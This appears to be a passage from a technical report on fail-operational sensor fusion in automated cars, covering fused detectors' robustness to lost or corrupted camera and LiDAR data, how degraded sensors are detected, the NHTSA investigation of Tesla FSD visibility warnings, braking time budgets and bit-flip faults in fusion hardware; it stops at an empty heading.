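Developers can remove several shared causes of failure by training each encoder alone, with its own data, labels and pretraining, until it can support a working detector. They then freeze the encoders and train only the fusion network. The camera encoder never trains alongside LiDAR, so it cannot come to rely on it. If the developers later replace the camera encoder, their tests of the LiDAR encoder and its own detector remain valid.

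The experiments give this approach some support. Gottschalk and colleagues tested changes to pairs of networks with the same input. Among the changes that did not use a special penalty, separate training data reduced the correlation most. Choi and colleagues found that fine-tuning, in which the encoders' weights change again, could increase the dependence between different encoders. However, their frozen encoders still shared many failures, and freezing prevents training from adjusting the encoders to suit the final output.

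Partial independence is still valuable. In the example with 1% shared causes, the two channels fail together once in a million hours, a hundred times less often than either channel fails individually. ISO 26262 requires sufficient independence rather than zero correlation. A manufacturer could therefore analyse the shared causes, reduce the important ones and claim a modest benefit from redundancy instead of the full reduction to 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

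Even with frozen encoders, the fusion network is still shared. To use the encoders as redundant channels, the car would also have to keep each encoder's own detector and compare the results outside the fused model. BMW's level 3 system has a similar arrangement. According to Werling and colleagues, a "Comfort Channel" that fuses all the sensors does the normal driving, and the car switches to a fallback path if checks based on at least two of the three single-sensor channels find a safety violation. With frozen encoders, the fused model and the checks could share encoders to save computing power, but a fault in one encoder would then affect both the driving and one of the checks.

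## How well fused models work when a sensor is lost or corrupted

Even if the camera and LiDAR encoders fail independently, the car can keep driving after one fails only if the rest of the model can use the remaining features. Researchers have tested this mainly on object detection, by removing or corrupting one sensor's data in *nuScenes* and scoring the detector again. These tests leave out the *nuScenes* radar data, so they don't show what a third type of sensor would add.

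### Losing a whole sensor

*SB-BEVFusion* compared three detectors with both sensors, with LiDAR alone and with cameras alone. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a dozen detectors, including *Cross Modal Transformer* (CMT) and the paper's own model, MoME. *MambaFusion* gives the percentage of mAP that its detector keeps after each sensor loss, and the last row of the table is calculated from those percentages.

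| Detector | mAP, both sensors | mAP, LiDAR only | mAP, cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9% | 56.4% | 1.1% |
| UniBEV | 64.2% | 58.2% | 35.0% |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.0% |
| CMT | 70.3% | 61.7% | 38.3% |
| MoME | 71.2% | 63.6% | 42.5% |
| MambaFusion | 74.9% | 63.8% | 50.4% |

BEVFusion has a separate encoder for each sensor, but it detected almost nothing without LiDAR. This failure comes largely from the layers after the encoders, which were trained only on complete pairs of camera and LiDAR features.

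SB-BEVFusion shows how much those later layers matter. It starts from BEVFusion, keeps the encoders frozen and averages the two sets of features instead of stacking them. It retrains only the later layers, for three passes through a mix of examples with both sensors, LiDAR alone and cameras alone. With cameras alone, mAP rose from 1.1% to 20.0%. The frozen camera encoder had therefore already been supplying useful information that the original later layers could not use. Accuracy with both sensors hardly changed, as mAP rose by half a point and NDS fell by slightly more.

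UniBEV did even better with cameras alone. *SB-BEVFusion* suggests that this may be because of how UniBEV places image features on the grid. UniBEV's encoders were also trained with sensors missing, while SB-BEVFusion reused a camera encoder that had been trained only together with LiDAR.

Training with missing sensors also explains the results of Park and colleagues, who tested ten fused detectors without LiDAR. Six scored 0.2% or less. The other four, which had all been trained with one sensor randomly withheld, scored between 35.0% and 42.5%.

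Losing the cameras lowers detection scores much less. The detectors in the table kept between 84% and 96% of their mAP, because LiDAR measures positions directly and the score depends heavily on position. But *nuScenes* scores only ten classes, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic cones. Traffic lights are not included, so losing the ability to tell red from green does not lower a detector's score.

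When one sensor failed, the better fused models did at least as well as older detectors that use only the remaining sensor. In the tests by Park and colleagues, the camera detector DETR3D reached 34.9% and the LiDAR detector CenterPoint 56.2%. This comparison favours the fused models because they have newer encoders. The single-sensor versions of CMT mentioned earlier did better than the fused version.

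### Short interruptions

A sensor can also drop out briefly, for instance because of a hardware glitch, and both sensors can drop out at once. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) simulated this by independently discarding each sensor's data at random. At a drop rate of 30% per sensor, both sensors work in 49% of frames, one is missing in 42%, and both are missing in 9%.

ModalPatch is an add-on that fills the gaps from memory and leaves the detector itself unchanged. For each sensor, it stores the feature maps of the last six frames. When new data fail to arrive, a small transformer estimates from the stored maps how the features have changed, and the add-on adds this change to the latest map:

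F̂ₜ = Fₜ₋₁ + ΔF

Here F̂ₜ is the predicted map, Fₜ₋₁ the latest stored map and ΔF the estimated change. The training data are complete, so the developers can compare every prediction with the real map and penalise the difference. A second component estimates how uncertain each part of a predicted map is. The camera and LiDAR maps then supplement each other through attention, which gives less weight to the uncertain parts.

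The table gives mAP for four detectors with and without the add-on. MEFormer is a detector that also aims to cope with missing sensors.

| Detector | No drops | 30% drops | 30% drops, ModalPatch | 50% drops | 50% drops, ModalPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2% | 48.9% | 56.6% | 35.5% | 46.3% |
| BEVFusion | 68.7% | 43.3% | 50.6% | 27.7% | 31.4% |
| CMT | 70.1% | 42.9% | 58.8% | 27.2% | 44.2% |
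| MEFormer | 71.5% | 45.4% | 59.0% | 27.9% | 44.1% |

For CMT at a 30% drop rate, the add-on recovers more than half of the loss. Most of the benefit comes from the past frames. At a 50% drop rate, prediction from these frames alone raises CMT from 27.2% to 40.5%, and the exchange between sensors adds another 3.7 points. The add-on slows the detectors from 5.3 to 4.9 frames per second on average.

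Predicted features become less reliable the longer a sensor is out, because the memory stores them in place of the missing ones and each new prediction inherits the errors of the last. After six missing frames in a row, or three seconds at the *nuScenes* annotation rate of two frames per second, the memory holds no real data from that sensor.

At a 30% drop rate, the chance that a sensor misses six given frames in a row is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%, so random drops rarely last that long. The experiment therefore measures how well a detector handles brief gaps in sensor data. A LiDAR with a broken motor, however, provides no data while the car brakes to a stop, which takes 12 seconds under moderate braking from 130 km/h.

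The study's camera-only result for CMT conflicts with the first table. With cameras alone and no random drops, its version of CMT scored 0.3%, whereas Park and colleagues measured 38.3%. Li and colleagues used the officially released weights and replaced missing data with zeros. Park and colleagues reproduced their result from the public code and describe CMT as a model that trains with sensors masked. Different weights, or a different way of representing the missing LiDAR, could explain the gap, but neither team discusses it. A safety case would have to cover the exact weights in the car and the exact signal that marks a sensor as missing, because the same architecture can fail almost completely or perform fairly well.

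### Partial losses

Mud on one side of a LiDAR blocks only part of its view. Park and colleagues simulated this by discarding LiDAR points more than 60 degrees from straight ahead. Mean average precision (mAP) fell to 22.0% for BEVFusion, 43.9% for CMT and 50.6% for MoME.

MoME performs better because it can use different sensors for different places. It has three decoders, one for LiDAR features, one for camera features and one for both. For each possible object, a router selects one decoder based on the features around the object's expected position. With the narrowed LiDAR, the router sent 62% of the possible objects to the camera decoder and the rest to the combined one. A full run takes 274 milliseconds, only 4 more than the single-decoder baseline.

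In another variant, all three decoders processed every object and the software kept the most confident answer. This variant's mAP was only 33.4% even with both sensors working, because the decoders' confidence scores were not on the same scale. An arbiter that compares the confidence of two separate driving systems could choose wrongly for the same reason.

MoME's router was trained only on complete sensor losses, and it reacts mainly to those. It sent every possible object to the LiDAR decoder when the cameras had failed completely, but in simulated fog it used the combined decoder for 99% of them, compared with 94% in clear conditions. MoME still reached 67.9% mAP in the fog, so combining the sensors may have been the right choice, but the router's behaviour would not have indicated that visibility was poor.

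*Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues, 2025) describes ReliFusion, a model that uses reliability scores instead of a router. It rates each sensor between 0 and 1 and multiplies that sensor's contribution by the rating. ReliFusion reached 52.4% mAP when the LiDAR covered 180 degrees, 44.9% when it covered 120 degrees, and 24.6% without LiDAR. With no LiDAR, a version without the ratings scored 20.4%, and a version that also lacked cross-attention and the combination of several frames scored 5.1%. Combining frames accounted for 12 of the 19.5 points between the full model and the
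 most reduced version, more than the ratings did.

ReliFusion's mAP fell from 70.6% to 68.3% when the front camera failed, and to 65.9% when all the other cameras failed instead. These losses were small partly because such detectors rely heavily on LiDAR.

### Sensors that deliver bad data

MultiCorrupt is a version of *nuScenes* with artificially damaged data at three levels of severity. The table shows the NDS scores reported in *SB-BEVFusion* for the mildest and most severe levels. With undamaged data, BEVFusion scores 70.3%, UniBEV 68.5% and SB-BEVFusion 69.7%.

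| Damage | BEVFusion | UniBEV | SB-BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing LiDAR beams | 63.4% to 30.5% | 61.8% to 39.8% | 62.2% to 31.9% |
| Fog | 64.8% to 34.5% | 63.6% to 36.5% | 64.6% to 35.7% |
| Motion blur | 66.9% to 49.9% | 63.5% to 44.3% | 66.3% to 52.0% |
| Sensors misaligned in space | 58.4% to 42.4% | 57.9% to 44.9% | 59.2% to 44.1% |
| Sensors misaligned in time | 62.8% to 46.8% | 61.2% to 46.5% | 62.5% to 47.1% |

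Training with missing sensors helped a lot when the LiDAR was lost, but it hardly helps when sensor data is damaged. Averaged over all damage types and levels, BEVFusion kept 74.9% of its NDS, UniBEV 76.6% and SB-BEVFusion 76.8%.

Switching off a badly damaged sensor can improve perception. UniBEV scored 39.8% at the most severe level of LiDAR beam loss, but 42.4% with the LiDAR removed altogether.

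Even at the mildest level of misalignment, SB-BEVFusion scored only 59.2%, compared with 69.6% on undamaged LiDAR data alone. Discarding the cameras might not have recovered all of the difference, because MultiCorrupt moves the LiDAR points themselves. In a separate test, *MambaFusion* left the LiDAR in place and shifted the cameras by 1 degree and 10 centimetres. NDS fell by 5.3 points, or by 3.2 points with a component that learns to realign the camera and LiDAR features.

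MambaFusion averaged 68.5% mAP across a wider set of corruptions, compared with 74.9% on clean data. It beat an earlier detector, RoboFusion, on every corruption except snow and fog, which are common causes of failure that degrade cameras and LiDAR together.

### What mAP leaves out

mAP is a metric for ranking detectors, and it weighs errors differently from a safety assessment. A missed car counts the same whether it is parked behind the automated car or stationary in its lane. With all its sensors working, MambaFusion scored 93.4% on pedestrians but 32.8% on construction vehicles, and 80.0% within 20 metres but 56.0% beyond 30 metres. *MambaFusion* gives no such breakdown for a lost sensor, so the detector's score of 50.4% without LiDAR doesn't show whether it still detects nearly every pedestrian close by or misses many of them. The paper's claim that the detector preserves "essential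 safety margins" after a sensor failure therefore goes further than its evidence.

The score can also exaggerate the danger. If a camera detects a pedestrian but misplaces them by 3 metres, the detection counts as wrong at three of the four distance limits, although it may be good enough to make the car brake.

Relative scores also need careful reading. The MoME variant that kept the most confident answer retained 113% of its mAP under sensor failures, the highest share of any version, because its mAP with working sensors was so low.

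mAP does not reflect whether misses are scattered or consecutive. Suppose a detector runs ten times per second and finds a pedestrian in 94 of 100 frames. At 50 km/h, a single missed frame shortens the car's warning distance by 1.4 metres, while six in a row shorten it by 8 metres.

Experiments on a real car suggest that such details matter. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars. They tested a small convolutional network that steered from camera images, and a modular system that grouped LiDAR points into obstacles and planned a path around them. Neither system is a fused transformer, but the study is one of the few to apply the same disturbances both to recorded data and on the road.

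Randomly thinning the LiDAR points removed up to 35% of the detections in the recorded data, yet the car completed its route. Impulse noise removed at most about 5%, but the car failed at all three noise strengths and collided in two of those drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that detected vehicles briefly disappeared and reappeared between frames, and concluded that even short gaps can cause a collision. Across all the LiDAR disturbances, the correlation between lost detections and failed drives was only 0.40. For the camera network, none of the five worst cases in the recorded data was among the five worst on the road.

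A camera network retrained on altered images completed all 12 runs on wet ground, in low sun, and with mud or raindrops on the windscreen, while the original network completed one. Both networks had trained on the same street, so the result does not show how they would drive elsewhere.

### Tests in which the model drives

Many studies of planning are open-loop, meaning that the model plans a path from recorded data but no vehicle follows it. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) illustrates the limits of this method with a camera-based planner, whose collision rate was 0.09% normally, 0.22% with only the front view and 1.83% with blank images. With blank images the planner cannot see the road, so its collision rate stayed below 2% mostly because short stretches of recorded driving seldom require a reaction.

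*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tested driving models with corrupted camera and LiDAR data. Two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, stayed close to the human driver's path but did poorly on collisions. Models that also process language had steadier collision rates, though for one of them, OpenEMMA, this was partly because its rate was already high with clean data.

In a closed-loop test, the model's decisions move the car and change what its sensors detect next. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in CARLA, a driving simulator, for their paper *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*. The car had one front camera and a LiDAR, and drove 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. The faults included mud on the lens, low light, a blocked sector of the LiDAR and complete signal loss, and each lasted the whole route.

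CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and falls with each violation. TransFuser is an established model that merges camera and LiDAR features through attention. VG-SAF is the team's own model, which estimates how reliable each part of the sensor data is.

| Damaged sensor | Equal weights | TransFuser | VG-SAF |
|---|---|---|---|
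| Camera | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| LiDAR | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The fusion method clearly affects driving, since all three models share the same encoders and training data. But even VG-SAF would be far from acceptable in a driverless car. With a damaged camera, it completed 91% of the distance with an infraction score of only 0.51. The comparison includes no runs with healthy sensors, so it ranks the models but doesn't show how much the sensor faults worsened each one's driving. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that VG-SAF can no longer find reliable areas in the data when a signal disappears completely, and suggest adding an external sensor-health signal or a fallback.

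In the simulation, a model that used only LiDAR often ran red lights, even where it had enough information to follow the road. Detection scores do not measure this danger.

There is less evidence on vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into driving actions. *Lost in Fog* (2026) points out that earlier robustness studies did not measure how corrupted sensor data affect such a model's reasoning and, through it, the path it plans.

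These models can fail to avoid an obstacle even when the sensors work, so restoring perception after a sensor failure is only part of what the car must do. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) inserted a stationary vehicle into 24 reconstructed scenes and let the model replan as it approached. Frontal collisions rose from about one in four runs to four in five. Of the 18 scenes the model had driven cleanly, 13 ended in a collision once the vehicle was added.

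### What a fail-operational test would record

In the CARLA test by Tao and colleagues, the fault was present from the start of the route. A fail-operational test would introduce it while the car is moving, for example on a bend at 130 km/h or just before a pedestrian steps off the kerb, and maintain it until the car has stopped. It would repeat each run without the fault, so that the difference shows what the fault caused. The main measurements would be:

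- how often the car misses an object within its stopping distance, and the longest unbroken gap in detection
- the time and distance from the fault to a safe stop, and where the car comes to rest
- collisions, lane departures, and braking hard enough to endanger the traffic behind

*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the comfort score in Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark, mostly measured how long the car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. A fail-operational test with this flaw would reward a car for stopping in a fast lane. The benchmark's default controller could also replace a model's steering with its own, which could hide the effect of a sensor fault.

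Deliberately introducing faults makes the amount of testing manageable. Suppose a LiDAR fails once in 10,000 hours. To keep accidents from this fault below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the car may mishandle at most one failure in 10,000. About 30,000 representative runs with a LiDAR failure and no accident would support that figure with 95% confidence, whereas ordinary driving would require 300 million hours without an accident. A simulator can produce 30,000 runs, but simulated faults may differ from real ones in appearance and duration. Engineers would therefore also need to inject faults into a real car, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did, and check that it fails in the same situations as the simulated one.

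## Whether the system can tell that a sensor has degraded

In a fault-injection test, the engineers know which sensor they have disturbed and when. On the road, the car's software has to infer this from the data, and how hard that is depends mostly on whether the sensor sends nothing or sends incorrect readings.

A missing signal is easy to detect. The LiDAR on the *nuScenes* cars completes a scan every 50 milliseconds, so a timer that tolerates three missed scans reports a dead unit after 150 milliseconds. The timer doesn't detect a camera that keeps repeating its last image, but a frame counter does. These checks need no knowledge of the scene, and engineers can specify and test them like conventional software.

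A dirty lens, fog, a misaligned LiDAR or interference from another car's radar doesn't affect the timing or counters of the sensor's frames, and each frame looks like one the sensor might normally produce. To find the fault, the software has to judge the content of the data without a correct version to compare it with.

### Why a fused model can hide the fault

A detector's confidence is a poor warning that a sensor has degraded. Suppose the output layer scores one spot in the image 4 for "empty road" and 0 for "pedestrian". Softmax converts these scores to 98% confidence that the road is empty, but that figure reflects only the difference between the two scores. If fog hides a pedestrian, the remaining pixels resemble an empty road, and even a well-trained network may report 98%.

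Fusion makes a degraded sensor harder to notice. If the camera and LiDAR have separate channels, dirt on the camera lens changes only the camera channel's output, so comparing the two can expose the fault. A fused model has a single output, which may hardly change while the LiDAR supplies most of the evidence. The dirt then resembles a latent fault, harmless until the car encounters something that only the camera can recognise, such as a red light.

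Fusing a corrupted sensor can also be worse than using one sound sensor, as *Perception Beyond the Visible* reported in October 2026. The main experiment behind this claim comes from *UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026), which compared four models that assign every LiDAR point to a class and separate individual objects. The score, panoptic quality, runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both finding objects and outlining them accurately. The night test used models trained only on daytime scenes.

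| Model | LiDAR-only version | Fused, camera working | Fused, camera dead | LiDAR-only version, night | Fused, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 | 63.1 | 60.0 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 | 63.3 | 60.6 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

Without the camera, three of the fused models scored 4 to 5 points lower than their LiDAR-only versions, although all of them had trained with the camera sometimes missing. At night, when the camera images were dark but still available, the same three models again did worse than LiDAR alone. UP-Fuse, which estimates how reliable the image features are, came close to its LiDAR-only version in both tests. The night test had only 15 scenes, so small differences in its results mean little.

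UP-Fuse's advantage looks smaller when measured by the drop from normal operation. It lost 7.0 points when the camera failed, while IAL lost 7.7. IAL's LiDAR-only version had the best result without a camera, 77.0, so a car that detected the failure and switched to that model would have done better than with any fused model in the table.

### Sensors that check themselves

Self-diagnosis uses only the sensor's own data. The software measures something that degradation should change, such as the sharpness of an image, the share of overexposed pixels or the number of LiDAR returns, and raises an alert if the value stays outside its normal range. A network trained on labelled examples of glare, fog and dirt can also detect degradation.

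This method misses damage that leaves the data looking normal, such as when a camera has turned by one degree but still takes sharp pictures. The method can also flag an unusual scene as a fault, since a snow-covered field has as few edges as a foggy street. Loosening the threshold to avoid such false alarms makes the monitor slower to report real faults.

The most detailed public evidence on self-diagnosis in customers' cars comes from the US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which a driver must supervise. FSD has no other type of sensor to compare its cameras with. In mid-2021, Tesla introduced software to detect degraded camera performance.

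### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

The road-safety regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes, to find out whether the system detects and responds appropriately to reduced visibility caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian in one of the crashes.

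NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed this first phase on 18 March 2026 and listed nine crashes, including the fatal one. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

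Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. This is the closest thing to a measured result for this kind of self-diagnosis, but it is weak evidence because a list of crashes leaves out every time the software gave a timely warning, and so cannot be used to calculate a detection rate. However, NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

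NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering more than 3.2 million cars. In its opening summary, the agency narrowed the question to whether the system can detect degradation and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), which makes 24 requests of Tesla, shows what evidence the agency thinks it needs to determine whether Tesla's system can recognise degraded visibility. For each visibility condition, Tesla must report how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to reach a decision, issue an alert and disengage. Tesla must also list the conditions that the system cannot recognise, and count the correct and incorrect results from two versions of its detection software. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow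 and removed its chime, and requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight answers, including those on the individual crashes and on "Radar Saves Us". The answers on time intervals and error counts were still due on 12 August. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a recall or of the case being closed, so the defect remains an allegation.

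### Comparing one sensor with another

A car with several types of sensor can check them against each other. The software aligns the detections from two sensors in time and space, pairs those within a metre or two of each other, and counts the unpaired ones.

Even when both sensors are healthy, many objects are detected through only one of them. In Cao and colleagues' 2026 comparison on *nuScenes*, 31% of all objects, and 24% of those within 10 metres, were found by only one of the two detectors. Tracking objects over time would reduce these figures, but a monitor would still have to look for a rise in the mismatch rate rather than treat every mismatch as a fault. If 24 mismatches in 100 nearby objects are normal, chance alone would typically move the count by about 4, so 40 would be a clear signal. The 100 objects should be separate ones, because the same parked car in ten successive frames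 adds little evidence. Collecting them may take seconds in a busy street and minutes on an empty motorway.

Objects that both detectors miss produce no disagreement, and fog makes these misses more common. A mismatch between two sensors also does not show which one is faulty. Calibration drift is easier to recognise because it shifts all the LiDAR points in the image in a consistent pattern.

A fused model can run this check only if each encoder keeps its own detector, which costs computing time.

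### Learned uncertainty

A network can also learn to predict how large its own error will be. Each prediction then consists of a value and a variance, and training penalises the network if its errors are larger or smaller than the variance implies. This captures noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty). To capture gaps in what the network has learned (epistemic uncertainty), developers train several networks and measure how far their predictions spread. For M networks with predictions μₘ, mean prediction μ̄ and variances σₘ², the total is:

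σ² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

Suppose three networks predict that the car will drift 10, 20 and 30 centimetres from the centre of its lane, each with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The average variance is 100, and the variance between the three predictions adds 67, so the combined standard deviation is about 13 centimetres. Developers then compare the predicted errors with the actual errors on held-back data and rescale the predicted errors to match. This step is called calibration, but it doesn't involve aligning the sensors.

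*Temporal Multimodal Probabilistic Transformers for Safety Monitoring in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Ahmed, Schmoeller da Roza and Mata, 2025) tested 24 versions of a safety monitor in the CARLA simulator. The monitor forecasts lane deviation from a sequence of sensor and control data. In the calibrated versions, the expected normalised calibration error was below 0.03, meaning that predicted and actual errors differed by less than 3% on average. The uncalibrated versions gave narrower predictions but were overconfident when wrong. Combining several networks made the monitor more robust but required considerably more computation.

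The 3% is an average over simulated driving, and calibration holds only in conditions like those in the calibration data. A network calibrated in clear weather may still be overconfident in fog. Adding networks doesn't fully solve this. Experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same data tend to share their most confident errors.

### Distance from familiar data

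Out-of-distribution detection instead checks whether the input resembles the training data. *Language-Enhanced Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Jhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version in latent space. An encoder turns a set of normal images into feature vectors, and the software averages them. It then measures how far a second set of normal images lies from that average and fits a curve to the distances. The software flags any new image beyond a threshold on the curve, which might be set to include 90% of normal images. At ten frames per second, that threshold would flag a normal frame about once a second, so a car would need a threshold that includes more normal images or would have to wait for several flags in a row.

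In the test, images of a clear noon road in CARLA counted as normal, and half of the test images showed other conditions, such as rain or darkness. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of abnormal images that the detector flags. A detector that flags every image would score 67 here. The method's performance depends heavily on the combination of encoder and disturbance. With ResNet, a convolutional encoder, the detector scored 96 for night and for defocused images, 82 for fog and 67 for rain, which is no better than flagging everything. With a vision transformer as the encoder, it scored 68 for night and 76 for fog.

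Distance also measures how unusual an input is rather than whether the sensor's view is impaired. An image of an unusually painted bus may lie far from the average even though the camera is working perfectly. If the training data include plenty of fog, a foggy image counts as familiar even when the fog hides a pedestrian.

UP-Fuse comes closer to measuring harm, because it estimates how far damage has moved the features. During training, the software makes a damaged copy of each image, for example by changing the brightness or blanking it out. A frozen encoder processes the original and the copy, and the distance d between their features shows how much the damage matters at each spot. A small network then learns to predict d from the damaged copy alone, since a car on the road has no clean original. The model multiplies the image features by:

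w = e^(−d)

Undamaged features keep a weight of 1. A predicted distance of 1 reduces the weight to 0.37, and a distance of 3 reduces it to 0.05. Attention then selects the relevant image features, and the model adds them to the LiDAR features.

Mohan and colleagues found that the predicted and true distances had a correlation of 0.96 for a camera that delivered nothing, 0.73 for fog, 0.69 for changes in brightness and 0.64 for changes in colour. The estimate is therefore most accurate when a camera delivers nothing, which a timeout would already catch. For fog, it accounts for only about half of the variation in the true distance.

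The model also handled calibration drift better than others. When the LiDAR and cameras were misaligned by 5 degrees, it lost 4.4 points of panoptic quality, while IAL lost 8.3. Mohan and colleagues credit the reliability estimate, although the sensor damage used in training did not include misalignment.

The model assigns a reliability weight only to the camera. It always uses LiDAR features at full weight, and it also uses LiDAR points to work out where each image feature belongs. A faulty LiDAR could therefore corrupt both sets of features without any reduction in weight. To slow down or stop in response to a low camera weight, the car still needs a component that reads the weight and a tested threshold for acting on it.

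### Deliberate interference with one sensor

A second sensor does not necessarily protect a model from attacks on the first, although engineers had often assumed it would because it can confirm or contradict the first. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi et al., 2023) tested six camera-LiDAR models and found that interfering with the camera input alone could mislead all six. The average detection score of a targeted object across the models fell from 0.73 to 0.16, even though such models usually rely less on the camera than on LiDAR.

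Researchers have since proved limits on the effect of a disturbance in one part of an image, but the 2025 certificates described earlier apply to image classifiers, not fused detectors. Other methods, such as UP-Fuse, give unreliable features less weight. However, UP-Fuse's robustness tests cover accidental faults, and its estimator is another learned network that an attacker might also mislead. Interference with the camera would not affect a LiDAR channel outside the fused model.

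### The time budget at 120 km/h

Detecting a degraded sensor is useful only if the car still has time to respond. ISO 26262 sets this time limit for faults as the fault-tolerant time interval, and the same reasoning applies to glare or fog.

Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, when low sun blinds its forward cameras and it has no other sensor facing ahead. Until that moment it could tell that the lane was clear for 150 metres. If it stops within that distance, it will not hit a stationary object it has never detected. With a detection time t₁, a decision time t₂, a delay t₃ before the brakes take full effect, a braking rate b and a clear distance D, the condition is:

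v(t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + v²/(2b) ≤ D

UP-Fuse processes 5.7 frames per second on a data-centre graphics card. If a monitor runs at that rate and waits for five abnormal frames in a row, detection takes 0.88 seconds. The other delays below are assumptions.

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, five frames | 0.88 s | 29 m |
| Decision to stop | 0.10 s | 3 m |
| Brakes take effect | 0.30 s | 10 m |
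| Braking at 6 m/s² | 5.56 s | 93 m |
| Total | 6.83 s | 135 m |

The car stops with 15 metres to spare. Each additional frame of waiting adds almost 6 metres, so a monitor that needed eight frames instead of five would exceed the limit. IAL, at 0.9 frames per second, would exceed the allowance in two frames. Braking more gently, at 3 metres per second squared, would also exceed the limit, because the braking alone takes 185 metres.

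If the system only alerts a driver, the total rises to 182 metres, because the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and the computer needs 0.1. An alert immediately before the impact, as in the Tesla crashes, leaves the driver almost none of that distance. With a clear view of only 100 metres, the automated car in the table could not have driven faster than about 100 km/h.

With a working LiDAR or radar, the car can keep checking the road while it slows down. It no longer has to stop within the 150 metres it had already seen, and can brake at a rate that is safer for the traffic behind. But the car steers by corrupted data until the monitor detects the glare and the model discounts the camera, which in this example takes about one second, or 33 metres of travel.

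## Computer faults in a shared fusion network

A car whose cameras, LiDAR and radar all work can still miss a pedestrian if the chip that combines their data makes an arithmetic error. Extra sensors do not help, because their data go through the same chip.

Cosmic radiation or a dip in voltage can flip a stored bit without damaging the chip. Engineers call this a soft error. Wear or a manufacturing defect can cause a permanent fault, in which part of a circuit always produces the same value. Either kind may have no effect, crash the program, or let it finish normally with a wrong result. The last case, called silent data corruption, is the hardest to handle because the computer reports no error.

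Silent errors are rare on any one chip but occur regularly across thousands. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of one such error every week or two while Google trained its Gemini models. A large fleet of cars also contains many thousands of chips.

### From one bit to a lost pedestrian

Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The exponent sets the power of two and the mantissa sets the digits. The number 0.2, for example, is 1.6 × 2⁻³. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits:

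| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.19999999 |
| Sign bit | −0.2 |
| Highest exponent bit | 6.8 × 10³⁷ |

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, traced this jump from 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷ in a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large networks. For any number between −2 and 2, which includes most weights, the highest exponent bit is 0, and flipping it multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸. The 16-bit format has a shorter exponent, so the same flip multiplies the number by 2¹⁶ and turns 0.2 into about 13,100.

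Suppose this happens to a 16-bit weight in the layer that computes the attention keys. Matrix multiplication combines that weight with one feature x of every token, so one entry in every key is now wrong. If keys have 64 entries and the matching entry of the query is 0.5, each token's score shifts by:

13,100 × 0.5 × x / √64 ≈ 820x

In the earlier example, the token for the pedestrian's position gave weights of 0.67 to a camera patch, 0.24 to LiDAR points and 0.09 to a radar return. If x is 0.08 for the camera, 0.05 for the LiDAR and 0.10 for the radar, their scores rise by 66, 41 and 82. After the softmax, the radar return has over a million times the weight of the camera patch. The camera and LiDAR data are still correct but contribute almost nothing.

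Softmax limits the damage by keeping every attention weight at or below 1, but it does not limit a fault in the values that attention averages. Faulty values reach the next normalisation step, which subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation. If one of 256 entries is 10,000 and the others are ordinary small numbers, normalisation shrinks the large entry to about 16. It also shrinks the differences among the other 255 entries, which described the pedestrian, by a factor of about 600.

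A bit flip in an activation usually corrupts one frame, while one in a weight corrupts every frame until the software reloads the weight. If the model has memory, an activation error may also carry into later frames.

### Injecting faults into transformers

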